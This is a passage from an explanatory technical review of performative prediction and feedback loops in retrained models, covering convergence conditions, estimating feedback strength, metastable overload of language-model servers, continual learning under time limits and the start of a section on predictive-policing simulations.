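The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error. A stable point is a θ that this step returns unchanged. The map D must stay fixed, so that the same model produces the same data in June as in March. This rules out drift from outside causes.

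A stable model is usually not the best one. Retraining compares all candidate models on data that the current model produced, but the best model, called performatively optimal, has the lowest loss on the data that it would produce itself.

An example adapted from the 2020 paper shows the difference. A shop has two equally large groups of customers. With no model, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second come back. The model predicts a return rate of 50% + θ for the first group and 50% − θ for the second, and staff give more attention to customers with higher predictions. As a result, a group's true return rate rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point its prediction is above 50%, and falls by 0.3 points for each point below.

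Repeated retraining settles at θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143, where the model correctly predicts that 64.3% of the first group will return. The lowest squared error comes from θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. That model predicts that 75% of the first group will return, but only 67.5% do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.225 instead of 0.230, because it widens the gap between the groups' return rates, which makes individual customers easier to predict. It also cuts the second group's return rate to 32.5%, so the model with the lowest error may be bad for the shop.

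### When repeated retraining settles

The main theorem in the 2020 paper uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when θ moves by one unit. The distance between two distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as θ leaves its best value. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or θ change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

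ε < γ/β

The model's effect on the data must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. If two models are one unit apart, the data they produce are at most ε apart, and the best models for those two sets of data are at most εβ/γ apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. At 0.5, ten rounds shrink the gap at least a thousandfold.

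Perdomo and colleagues also gave examples of how retraining can fail when each assumption is dropped. Without curvature, it can fail however weak the feedback is. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome is ε times the deployed θ, and the loss is the outcome multiplied by the new θ. Retraining then changes any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1, so the versions alternate forever. Without smoothness, the loss can have a sharp kink, and a small change in the data can move the best model from one side of it to the other.

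If the data react too strongly to the model, successive versions can diverge. With squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. When ε is 1, θ rises by one every round and no stable point exists. When ε is above 1, a stable point exists, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there.

The theorem also requires the data to change continuously with the model. Suppose drivers avoid a road if an app gives it at least a 50% chance of congestion, and crowd onto it otherwise. A model retrained only on the latest day predicts a 0% chance, then 100%, then 0% again, and is wrong every day. Jumps like this are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and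 graduation rates jump at the cutoff. A fraud model that blocks every payment above a certain score creates the same kind of jump.

When the condition does hold, the distance between the stable model and the best model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. With strong feedback this limit is too loose to be useful, and Farina and Perdomo point to worst-case examples in which a stable model has the highest loss of any model.

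### A loop in one equation

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simpler loop that he can solve exactly, including when feedback is strong. Let f_t be the prediction in round t for one kind of case, such as the watch time of a particular video. The average outcome is s + b·f_t, where s is the part that the model does not affect. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, k·f², which discourages large predictions. The next prediction is therefore

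f_{t+1} = (s + b·f_t)/(1 + k)

If the loop settles, it does so at s/(1 + k − b). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by b/(1 + k), so the loop settles from any starting point only if b lies between −(1 + k) and 1 + k. Without the penalty, this is the same as the 2020 condition, because β equals γ for the squared error and ε equals |b|.

The table shows five cases with s = 1, all starting from a prediction of zero.

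| b | k | Next four predictions | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | runs away |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67, 1.2, 1.63, 1.97 | settles at 3.33 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | swings ever wider |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67, 0.13, 0.56, 0.22 | settles at 0.37 |

After a loop settles, its predictions can be accurate and still be a poor measure of a video's quality. In the first row, the prediction is 2 and the outcome is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the forecast is accurate. But half of that watch time comes from the video's position on the page, so anyone who reads the prediction as a measure of quality will overrate the video by a factor of two.

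In the third row, even the forecast is wrong. The model predicts 3.33, the outcome is 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5, and every retraining returns 3.33. In the last row, the model predicts 0.37 and the outcome is 0.56. The penalty stabilises both loops by keeping each prediction a third below the outcome. With a much stronger penalty, k = 99, the loop in the third row would settle almost at once, but at a useless prediction of 0.01. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a stronger penalty can remove the meaningful stable points.

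Hardt gives a formula, s/(1 − b), for converting the penalised result back into the stable point of the original problem. With s = 1 and b = 1.2, this gives −5. That value is consistent, since 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5, but the watch time of a video cannot be negative. In such a case, recovering s is more useful.

### Measuring feedback from successive versions

To recover s, the platform needs to know b. In Hardt's equation, two retraining steps reveal it, because each change in the prediction is b/(1 + k) times the previous change:

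b = (1 + k)(f_{t+2} − f_{t+1})/(f_{t+1} − f_t)

In the third row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.67 and then by 0.53. The second rise is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying 0.8 by 1.5 gives b = 1.2. The same steps then give s = 1. This calculation works before the loop settles, so a company could in principle detect a runaway loop after two rounds.

Drift makes this estimate unreliable. Suppose the model has no effect on the outcome and there is no penalty, but s rises by 0.1 every round. Each prediction is then 0.1 higher than the last, so the ratio of successive changes is 1 and the formula gives b = 1, the strength at which a loop starts to run away. Steady drift eventually produces this answer for any true b between −1 and 1. More generally, Hardt shows that when s or b varies over time, the ratio mixes these changes with the feedback.

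Sampling noise causes a different error once a loop has settled, because the remaining changes in its predictions are mostly noise. Without a penalty, applying the formula across many kinds of case gives about −(1 − b)/2, which is −0.25 when the true value, b, is 0.5. The estimate is therefore most reliable just after a large change in the model, over a period too short for much drift.

The platform could avoid the problem with drift by randomly splitting its visitors between two versions of the model. The same s applies to both groups, so the difference in their average outcomes, divided by the difference in the predictions, gives b. This works only if visitors in one group don't affect those in the other and there are enough cases to measure the difference.

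### How thin data and feedback combine

The equation so far assumes that each version learns the average outcome exactly. In practice it learns from n cases, which adds a sampling error with variance σ²/n. That error becomes part of the deployed prediction, changes the next outcomes by b times its size, and so enters the next training set. With no penalty, the variance V of the predictions around the stable point must satisfy V = b²V + σ²/n in the long run. For b between −1 and 1, this gives

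V = (σ²/n)/(1 − b²)

This result follows from Hardt's equation if independent noise is added in each round, though Hardt does not state it. Feedback therefore reduces the effective number of cases from n to n(1 − b²). At b = 0.9, a prediction from a round of 100 cases is as noisy as one from 19 cases without feedback. The table shows the standard deviation of the prediction when σ = 1.

| b | 400 cases per round | 100 cases per round | 25 cases per round |
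|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 or −0.9 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 or −0.99 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.42 |

The effects of having fewer cases and of feedback multiply. Compared with 100 cases and no feedback, losing three quarters of the cases doubles the noise, feedback of 0.9 multiplies it by 2.3, and the two together multiply it by 4.6. If each version learns only from the latest round, retraining four times as often adds as much noise as losing three quarters of the traffic, because n is the arrival rate λ multiplied by the time between retrainings.

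The same amount of noise matters more when feedback is negative. With s = 1 and b = 0.9, the prediction settles at 10, so noise of 0.23 is about 2% of it. With b = −0.9, it settles at 0.53, and the same noise is 44% of it. The drawback of positive feedback is that errors last. At b = 0.9, a chance error takes about seven rounds to halve, so if a platform retrains weekly, one unrepresentative week can affect it for well over a month.

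Feedback also changes how much error drift causes. If s rises by v per hour and the platform retrains every R hours, each deployed prediction eventually trails the outcome it produces by vR/(1 − b). With v = 0.01 and daily retraining, the gap is 0.24 without feedback, 0.48 at b = 0.5 and 2.4 at b = 0.9. The gap grows with b because each new version raises the outcome that the next version has to match.

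Published results show that noise also carries over between rounds in more general models. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, worked out how far the results of repeated retraining on large finite samples differ from those of retraining on unlimited data. The uncertainty in each round includes contributions from all the earlier ones. They also proved that, under their conditions, no estimator in a broad class is more precise than repeated retraining in large samples, so a cleverer way of fitting the same data wouldn't remove the problem.

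Hardt analyses a model whose parameters move a small step after every case, and which is redeployed each time. With a fixed step size, some error always remains, and his upper limit on it grows as b approaches 1 + k. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the error disappears, but the model also responds ever more slowly to drift.

The finite-sample theorem in the 2020 paper requires feedback to be at most half as strong as the main theorem allows. Its worst-case sample size grows exponentially with the number of variables in each case, so with ten variables, halving the tolerated error takes about a thousand times as many cases per round.

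A sample can also mislead because the people in it react to a model differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a navigation company that tests a new model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users' behaviour confirms the predictions but the wider population's behaviour contradicts them. The researchers proved limits on the resulting error, which depend on the sample size and the share of users who changed their behaviour. They illustrated these limits with German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and a model that helps job centres decide who gets training. The limits loosen as the centres assign more people to training, so a model is harder to check on past data when it affects more people.

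### Stability from a mixture of models

When feedback is strong, finding a stable point can be hard for any method, not just retraining. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient method. This holds even with squared error and data that respond linearly. Hardt's equation is easier to solve because the predictions in it can take any value, which leaves only linear equations. The hard cases have many parameters that affect one another, each limited to a range such as 0 to 1.

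Farina and Perdomo get round this by letting the organisation choose among several models at random. They call a mixture of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. Their theorem uses no-regret algorithms, a standard tool for learning from a stream of cases. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm guarantees that the average regret per round falls towards zero. They prove that if such an algorithm produces T versions of a model, choosing among them with equal probability gives a mixture that is stable up to the average regret.

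The theorem requires no assumption about how people respond to the predictions, because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to a model is no worse than such an opponent. The rest of the proof shows that the random differences between the observed cases and their expected values average out.

In the congested road example, if the app averages all the days so far instead of using only the latest one, its predictions run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and approach one half. The road is congested on about half the days, so one half is the fixed prediction with the lowest squared error on that record. But the stable predictions don't help drivers, because the road keeps alternating between clear and congested and each forecast is still wrong by about one half.

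Averaging over the whole history also conflicts with the advice to forget old data when the world drifts. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of change. In their model the data in round t come from

(1 − α_t)·D(θ_t) + α_t·P_t

where P_t is a distribution that changes for outside reasons and α_t is its weight, between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to this case, and to data that depend on every earlier model, but the guarantee then means less. It only ensures that the algorithm does about as well on average as the best fixed model. If the true value rises steadily from 1 to 9, the best fixed prediction is 5, which is off by 2 on average, and an algorithm that is just as inaccurate meets the guarantee.

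The theorem is more helpful when several organisations' models affect the same data, as with competing navigation apps. An earlier condition required the square root of the sum of the companies' squared εβ/γ values to be below 1, so four companies with a value of 0.5 each would fail it. Under the new theorem, the mixture of all the companies' model versions is stable for any number of companies, provided each uses a no-regret algorithm.

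The main practical drawback is the number of model versions that must be deployed. For a general convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight), the remaining instability after T deployments falls as 1/√T, so reducing it to 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year.

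Their second method therefore chooses each deployment to rule out as many candidates as possible. It deploys a model from near the middle of the range of possible parameters and uses the resulting data to estimate the direction in which the loss falls. It then discards the candidates on the other side and repeats with the rest. Finally, it calculates how often to use each deployed model, which requires no further deployments. Reaching a remaining instability of g with d parameters takes about d·log(1/g) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They proved that no method can do much better when g is below 1/d.

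For a model with g = 0.01, that is on the order of 50 deployments with ten parameters and 5,000 with a thousand. Only the first is feasible within a year or two. The method also needs a convex loss, and the losses used to train neural networks are generally non-convex. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture has an instability of at least 1/4.

A mixture can also give two identical loan applicants different scores because of a random draw. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the organisation can avoid this by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture that the second method finds, which produces a single stable model. Stability is possible without the old condition, but meeting it guarantees that a single model is enough.

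### Amplification and stable signals

Many researchers worry that these loops amplify a model's mistakes. The usual examples are police patrols, recommendations, and language models trained on generated text. Hardt argues that retraining instead tends to find the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even if that part is small. The two views depend on different assumptions about the data.

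For positive feedback, Hardt proves that retraining still converges to the ranking by quality if the platform rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. The proof treats each set of predictions as a vector and tracks its angle to the vector of true quality. Suppose a video's quality contributes 10% to the clicks it gets and its predicted popularity contributes 90%. Each round then multiplies the tangent of half the angle by at most 0.9. An initial ranking unrelated to quality starts at 90 degrees and is guaranteed to be within about 11 degrees after 22 rounds. With monthly retraining that takes almost two years, and viewers' tastes may change sooner.

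The result applies only to the ranking, not to the size of the predictions. Without rescaling and with b = 0.9, videos with s = 1 and s = 1.1 settle at 10 and 11, so feedback increases the difference between them from 0.1 to 1. If the platform pays creators according to watch time, feedback has amplified a small advantage tenfold even though the ranking is correct.

Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. Suppose video A has s = 1 and b = 0.2, while video B has s = 0.8 and b = 0.6, perhaps because B benefits more from a place at the top of the page. With no penalty, A settles at 1.25 and B at 2. Both predictions are accurate and stable, but the worse video ranks first. Hardt notes that when feedback differs in this way, the stable point may not follow the signal's direction. His result on convergence to the ranking by quality therefore depends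 on how similar the feedback is across cases.

He also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. Given unlimited data, a model can make some videos rare without changing what it eventually learns about them, but it can't remove them entirely. Lenders that reject whole groups of applicants break this assumption, as does a payment company that blocks every order of a certain type. If the company then records all blocked orders as fraud, the recorded outcome is the model's own decision. In the equation, s is 0 and b is 1, so every prediction is a stable point and retraining can't correct a mistake. Manapat's remedy of letting a random few through restores outcomes that don't depend on the model.

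The amount of independent data matters in the same way for language models. Hardt analyses a series of models, each trained on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model, assuming perfect training on unlimited data. If human text is a constant 10% of the mixture, the error shrinks by 10% each round, so about a tenth of the initial error remains after 22 rounds. If developers also keep all the old text, the error eventually falls only in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

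The error still disappears if the share of human text falls over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite. A share that falls as 1/t meets this condition. A share that starts at 10% and halves every round does not, and about 81% of the initial error never disappears. Some error can remain even if human text arrives at a constant rate, because the amount of generated text may grow fast enough to keep the sum of the human shares finite.

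## Experiments with data streams that do not wait for the model

Most of the calculations so far have been for models that keep up with their data. Suppose instead that a fraud model can score 100 payments a second, but 120 a second arrive for ten minutes. The load ratio, ρ, is 1.2, and the backlog grows by 20 payments a second, reaching 12,000 after ten minutes. A new payment then waits two minutes for its score. If arrivals fall to 80 a second, the model clears the backlog in another ten minutes, but if they fall only to 95, it takes 40 minutes.

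Waits lengthen well before the load ρ reaches 1, because arrivals are uneven and a system can't save unused capacity from a quiet second for a busy one. In the simplest queue, one server handles cases in order, and the gaps between arrivals and the processing times vary at random. The average time from arrival to answer is then the average processing time divided by 1 − ρ, which is 2 processing times at 50% load, 5 at 80%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. If scoring a payment takes 10 milliseconds on average, a rise in load from 80% to 95% increases the average response time from 50 to 200 milliseconds, although the system still scores every payment.

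Burstier arrivals lengthen waits even at the same average rate. The usual measure of burstiness is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, which is 1 for the random arrivals above. By a standard approximation, raising it to 2 makes the time spent queueing 2.5 times as long, so the average response time at 80% load rises from 5 processing times to 11. *EAServe* (2026) reports a test of this change on a system that runs a model for images and text. Throughput fell by only 3%, but the 99th-percentile wait for an answer to start rose from 10.2 to 16.5 seconds.

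### Retries that outlast a surge

These backlogs disappear some time after traffic returns to normal, but they may persist if the programs sending the requests give up waiting and try again. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls the general pattern a metastable failure. A temporary trigger overloads a system, and a self-sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. In a passage quoted by Brooker (2021), the paper calls this effect the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same failure.

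*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. If a surge leaves more than 140 requests in the queue, a new request waits more than four steps, so the client resends it. With at least two copies of each request, at least 60 arrive per step, and the queue keeps growing after the surge ends. The server also wastes capacity answering copies of requests it has already answered.

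In this example, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. It also disappears if the server handles original requests before retries. The 30 new requests then get prompt answers and produce no retries, which leaves 5 units of capacity per step to clear the old retries. Randomising the delay before each retry also helps. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a test in which 100 AI agents retried after the same fixed interval, and the synchronised waves of requests overwhelmed the server between the agents and the model.

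Such failures also happen in practice. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 failures at 11 organisations, mostly using public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. Companies usually publish reports only on severe incidents, so milder, unreported outages may be shorter.

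Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, reproduced a retry failure on a working language-model server. Calls arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. The surge left a backlog that would take 1.7 × 107, or about 182, seconds to clear at full capacity. The server had 0.4 of its capacity to spare after the surge, so clearing the backlog should take about 455 seconds. When clients didn't retry, service recovered after 480 to 540 seconds.

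When clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, the server delivered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. This happened because four attempts per call raise the load from 0.6 to 2.4.

As a remedy, Zhang and Wang had the server cancel its work on a call when the client gave up. Across three models, the server still delivered only 13% to 38% of the later calls. In the model they traced, retries that reached the front of the queue typically did so less than half a second before their deadlines, so the client gave up after the server had started reading the prompt, and the call went to the back of the queue again. Attempts that the server later cancelled accounted for 79% to 85% of its prompt-reading work. The server's standard counter missed a third to a half of this work because it counts a prompt only when the first piece of the answer appears.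 Calculating ρ from that counter would have underestimated the load.

Two other remedies restored service. The first capped retries at 10% of first attempts and refused the rest, so many calls from the surge never got an answer. The second connected each retry to the job already running for the same call, and every call got an answer, though some were late. This method failed if the server had cancelled the job before the retry arrived, but worked again when Zhang and Wang delayed cancellation by ten seconds.

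A system can also get stuck without any retries. AI agents resend a growing conversation with every call, and servers save time by caching their earlier work on it. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent such a server 3.3 new agent sessions a minute, with a ten-minute surge. The server recovered within twenty minutes after a 33% surge. After a 100% surge, the typical wait for the start of an answer rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds. Only 17 of the sessions that arrived in the following hour were completed to the required standard, compared with 138 without a surge.

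The extra sessions had pushed older conversations out of the cache. The server then had to process those conversations again, so sessions lasted longer and more of them competed for the cache. Before the surge, the server was processing 2,500 new prompt tokens (pieces of text) a second and could handle 31,000, so ρ for this work was 0.08. Afterwards, the same rate of new sessions required 28,000 to 35,000 tokens a second, a ρ of 0.9 to 1.1. A low ρ therefore shows that a server has enough spare capacity only if the work per request stays the same. In a related experiment with a burst of short sessions, Lu and colleagues ended all the burst sessions at once, and service recovered within two minutes.

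### When training falls behind

A model that keeps learning as data arrive may answer every case on time but fall behind on training, and then its answers come from an outdated version. Researchers in continual learning, the study of such models, long ignored this problem because their test programs paused the data until training had finished.

*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) tests methods on a stream that continues while the model trains. It gives the example of a system that takes ten minutes to train on one minute's worth of tweets. At 350,000 tweets a minute, about 3.1 million are waiting by the time it finishes. In the test, if a method's training on a batch takes k times the interval between batches, it trains on only one batch in k, and the latest finished version of the model makes the predictions for every batch.

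Ghunaim and colleagues tested methods on a stream of 39 million time-stamped photographs, with the task of identifying which of 712 regions each was taken in. The simplest method, replay, trained on each new batch of 128 photographs together with 128 older ones from a memory. The researchers set the speed of the stream so that replay could just keep up. Replay placed 20.3% of the photographs correctly. PoLRS, which trains three copies of the model to choose a learning rate, reached 13.6%. GSS, which needs about six times as much computation as replay because it selects a varied set of examples to remember, reached 9.1%.

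The methods that need more computation might have done worse only because they trained on less data. To check, Ghunaim and colleagues gave replay extra training steps on each batch, so that it skipped as many batches as the method they were comparing it with. Replay still did better, but by at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with 11 in the original test. The researchers then slowed the stream until every method could use every batch, and gave replay the same amount of computation as the other method. Replay beat GSS by 17 points and PoLRS by 9.5. The speed of the stream therefore explains only part of the result, since these methods did poorly on this task even when they had enough time.

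*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on models that adapt to unfamiliar inputs during use, without labels. The inputs were photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur or fog. A slow method adapted to only some of the batches, and the most recently adapted version of the model made predictions for the rest.

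Without time limits, a 2023 method called SAR had an error rate of 56.2% and a 2020 method called SHOT had 59.9%. On the timed stream, SAR's error rate rose to 63.4%, while SHOT's fell slightly to 59.1%. A method that cleans up each picture with an image generator was 810 times slower than the stream, and its error rate rose from 64.4% to 82.0%, the same as that of a model with no adaptation. On another dataset, the error rate of a method called RoTTA rose from 26.5% to 49.0%, worse than the 43.5% of a model that never adapted.

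Skipping batches sometimes helped. When one kind of damage followed another without a reset, some methods overfitted to the early kinds, and adapting less often reduced this. Alfarra and colleagues also repeated the test at slower speeds, down to a sixteenth of full speed. Of the methods compared, SHOT ranked last at an eighth of full speed or less and second at half speed or more. A ranking of methods therefore applies only to the arrival rates tested.

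### Tempora: accuracy with a deadline

In the main test by Alfarra and colleagues, every case gets an answer because a second copy of the model runs alongside the one that is adapting, and the test ignores the resources this second copy uses. A small device may have room for only one copy, so *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) counts a batch as lost if the model is too busy to take it. It also measures arrivals in milliseconds, whereas the earlier tests defined the stream's speed relative to a model's speed. A camera's frame rate, for example, doesn't depend on which model analyses the pictures.

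Their first measure is for streams that arrive at fixed intervals. If α is the share of batches that the system serves, its utility is

utility = α × accuracy on the batches served

An unadapted model that serves everything with accuracy a₀ has a utility of a₀. Adaptation is worthwhile only if

accuracy on the batches served > a₀/α

If a method serves half the batches, it has to be twice as accurate as the unadapted model to be worth using.

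When a method takes longer than the gap between batches, the share of batches it serves, α, is close to 1/ρ, where ρ is the load ratio. CMF, the most accurate method overall without time limits, takes 160 milliseconds per batch of 64 pictures. If a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, ρ is about 4 and CMF serves 25% of the batches. It classifies 46% of the pictures in those batches correctly, so its utility is 11.5%. The unadapted model has an accuracy of 18.2% on these damaged pictures but serves them all, so CMF would need an accuracy of about 72% to match its utility.

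The table gives the utility of four options at the five arrival rates that Sreeram and colleagues tested. AdaBN only recalculates some averages inside the network, while ETA and CMF also retrain part of it.

| Gap between batches | No adaptation | AdaBN | ETA | CMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.9 ms | 18.2% | 30.8% | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| 56.4 ms | 18.2% | 31.7% | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| 79.8 ms | 18.2% | 31.7% | 39.2% | 23.9% |
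| 112.8 ms | 18.2% | 31.7% | 48.4% | 34.3% |
| 159.6 ms | 18.2% | 31.7% | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| No time limit | 18.2% | 31.7% | 48.4% | 49.1% |

In a shop's surveillance system, the shortest gap corresponds to about 53 cameras and the longest to 13. If the shop adds cameras without adding computers, the best method changes from CMF to ETA and then to AdaBN, although the pictures are no harder to classify.

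The results also depend on whether the system can store a batch while it is busy. AdaBN takes 41.1 milliseconds per batch, just over the shortest gap between batches. Without storage, it is still busy when every second batch arrives, so it misses that batch, waits for the next one and serves only 50% of them. Room to store one batch raises this to 97%.

The second measure covers cases where a person is waiting at a screen for the prediction. Every prediction arrives, but its value falls as the delay grows and is halved when the total wait reaches a chosen limit. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, CMF's utility is 3.8% and AdaBN's is 28.4%. With a limit of one second, CMF's utility is 43.7%, and ETA's is the highest at 45.6%.

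Under the third measure, a method has a fixed total of extra computing time, as on a battery-powered drone, and can't adapt after using it up. With a limit of one second, most of the methods that retrain the network did far worse than no adaptation; ETA's utility, for example, was 0.9%. These methods had discarded statistics stored during the original training and had processed too few pictures to replace them. SHOT-IM, a variant of SHOT that keeps the old statistics, reached 32.2%.

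Sreeram and colleagues ran 240 timed tests of each method, one for each combination of 15 kinds of damage and 16 time limits. Without time limits, CMF had been the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage, but it lost 211 of the timed tests and did worse than no adaptation in 79. ETA had never come first without time limits, but it won 103 of the timed tests.

The finding that rankings change holds more widely than ETA's success. With a different kind of network, the method NEO won the most timed tests, and the winners also changed on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Each test contained only one kind of damage, and the model started afresh for the next. The results are therefore little evidence of how the methods would perform on a stream that changes from fog to snow while the model is adapting.

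### Fast and slow learning together

If retraining the whole network takes too long, one option is to retrain only its final layer. Most of an image classifier is a backbone, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called features, and a small final layer turns the features into a label. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) trains the final layer on every batch and retrains the backbone more slowly, on samples.

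The fast part reuses the features that the system has to calculate for its predictions anyway. Let F be the features of a batch and Y its correct labels, written as tables of numbers. The system keeps two running totals, adding FᵀF to G and FᵀY to C, and periodically calculates the final layer as

W = (G + kI)⁻¹C

where k is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. If the backbone doesn't change, this gives the same final layer as fitting a regression with a small penalty to every case so far, without storing the cases. Updating the totals takes about 1% of the available computation or less.

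The slow part retrains the backbone on a random sample from the previous group of batches while it collects a sample from the current group. When data arrive faster, the system has less computing time per batch, so it takes a smaller sample. Retraining changes the features, which would make the running totals out of date, so the system uses the sample to estimate a matrix T that converts old features into new ones. It then replaces G with TᵀGT and C with TᵀC.

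Arockiaraj and colleagues compared DuoCL with eight methods that train by repeatedly adjusting the network, using four image datasets and three computing budgets per batch. A smaller budget is equivalent to faster arrivals. On average, DuoCL was 9.67 percentage points more accurate than the best of the eight. The gain was smallest (0.45 points) on CIFAR-10 with the largest budget and greatest (21.26 points) on CLEAR-100 with the smallest. On CLEAR-100, cutting the budget by two thirds raised replay's load ratio from 2 to 6 and lowered its accuracy from 73.1% to 52.2%, while DuoCL's accuracy stayed at about 83.9%.

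Most of this advantage probably comes from the fast part. In a separate test, where new classes appeared gradually, the best method that trained by adjusting the network reached 61.7%. The fast part of DuoCL alone reached 81.7%, and adding the slow part raised this to 86.6%. In one of eight comparisons on another task, the fast part did better alone than with the slow part. All these tests used networks already trained on large image collections, which makes a fixed backbone more useful than it might be on unfamiliar data.

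The running totals also keep every case. This helps when estimating a fixed relationship, but after concept drift in the narrow sense, the old cases outweigh the new ones for a long time, however quickly the system adds each new label. DuoCL's main tests introduce new classes and new-looking pictures, which don't create this conflict between old and new cases.

### Bursts and late labels

All four of these learning experiments keep the arrival rate constant within a run. The photographs in the test by Ghunaim and colleagues have real timestamps, but these determine only the order of the photographs, which arrive in equal batches at equal intervals. Sreeram and colleagues leave variable rates to future work.

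Judging by the reported figures, uneven arrivals could change which method is better, even if the average arrival rate stays the same. ETA takes 97.7 milliseconds per batch, so it can serve every batch if they arrive steadily every 112.8 milliseconds. Suppose instead that 1,000 batches arrive 39.9 milliseconds apart, followed by a pause that brings the average gap back to 112.8 milliseconds. ETA then serves only about 41% of the batches, and its utility falls from 48% to about 19%, below AdaBN's utility of about 31%. If the system could store the whole backlog, ETA could serve every batch, but the last would wait almost a minute.

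The surge experiments by Zhang and Wang and by Lu and colleagues change the rate within a run, but they measure whether answers arrive, not whether they are correct. Zhang and Wang's prompts were random sequences of tokens, which have no correct answer. So neither kind of experiment tests what happens when a surge and drift occur together, as they might on the first day of a sale.

The continual-learning tests also provide each label immediately after the prediction. When labels arrive late, even measuring a model's accuracy becomes difficult, and more traffic can make it harder. Prati and de Faria calculate the probability that a window of W recent cases contains no confirmed example of a class. It is (1 − p)^W if a share p of cases belongs to the class and cases arrive independently. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a window of 2,300 payments contains no fraud about 1% of the time.

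If labels take an hour and 1,000 payments arrive per hour, only the oldest 1,300 payments in the window have labels, and the chance that none of them is a confirmed fraud rises to 7%. If traffic doubles, only 300 have labels, and the chance is 55%. When a window has no confirmed fraud, nobody can calculate what share of frauds the model caught. A window fixed in hours would avoid this problem, because it would hold more payments as traffic increased.

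Bursts of fraud have a similar effect. Prati and de Faria model them as a process that switches on and off at random. If frauds come in runs of ten on average, with one run per 5,000 payments, they still make up 0.2% of payments. But a window of 2,300 payments contains no fraud about 63% of the time, even if every label arrives immediately.

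## Simulations and experiments on feedback loops

In the experiments with timed streams, the same photographs arrived in the same order whatever the model predicted. To study feedback, researchers need a setting in which predictions change the later data. They usually simulate one, because they can't rerun the same year in a real city or hospital with a different model. A simulation needs a rule for how people respond to the model, and the results depend partly on that rule.

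### Police patrols

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested an algorithm published by the company PredPol, using police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

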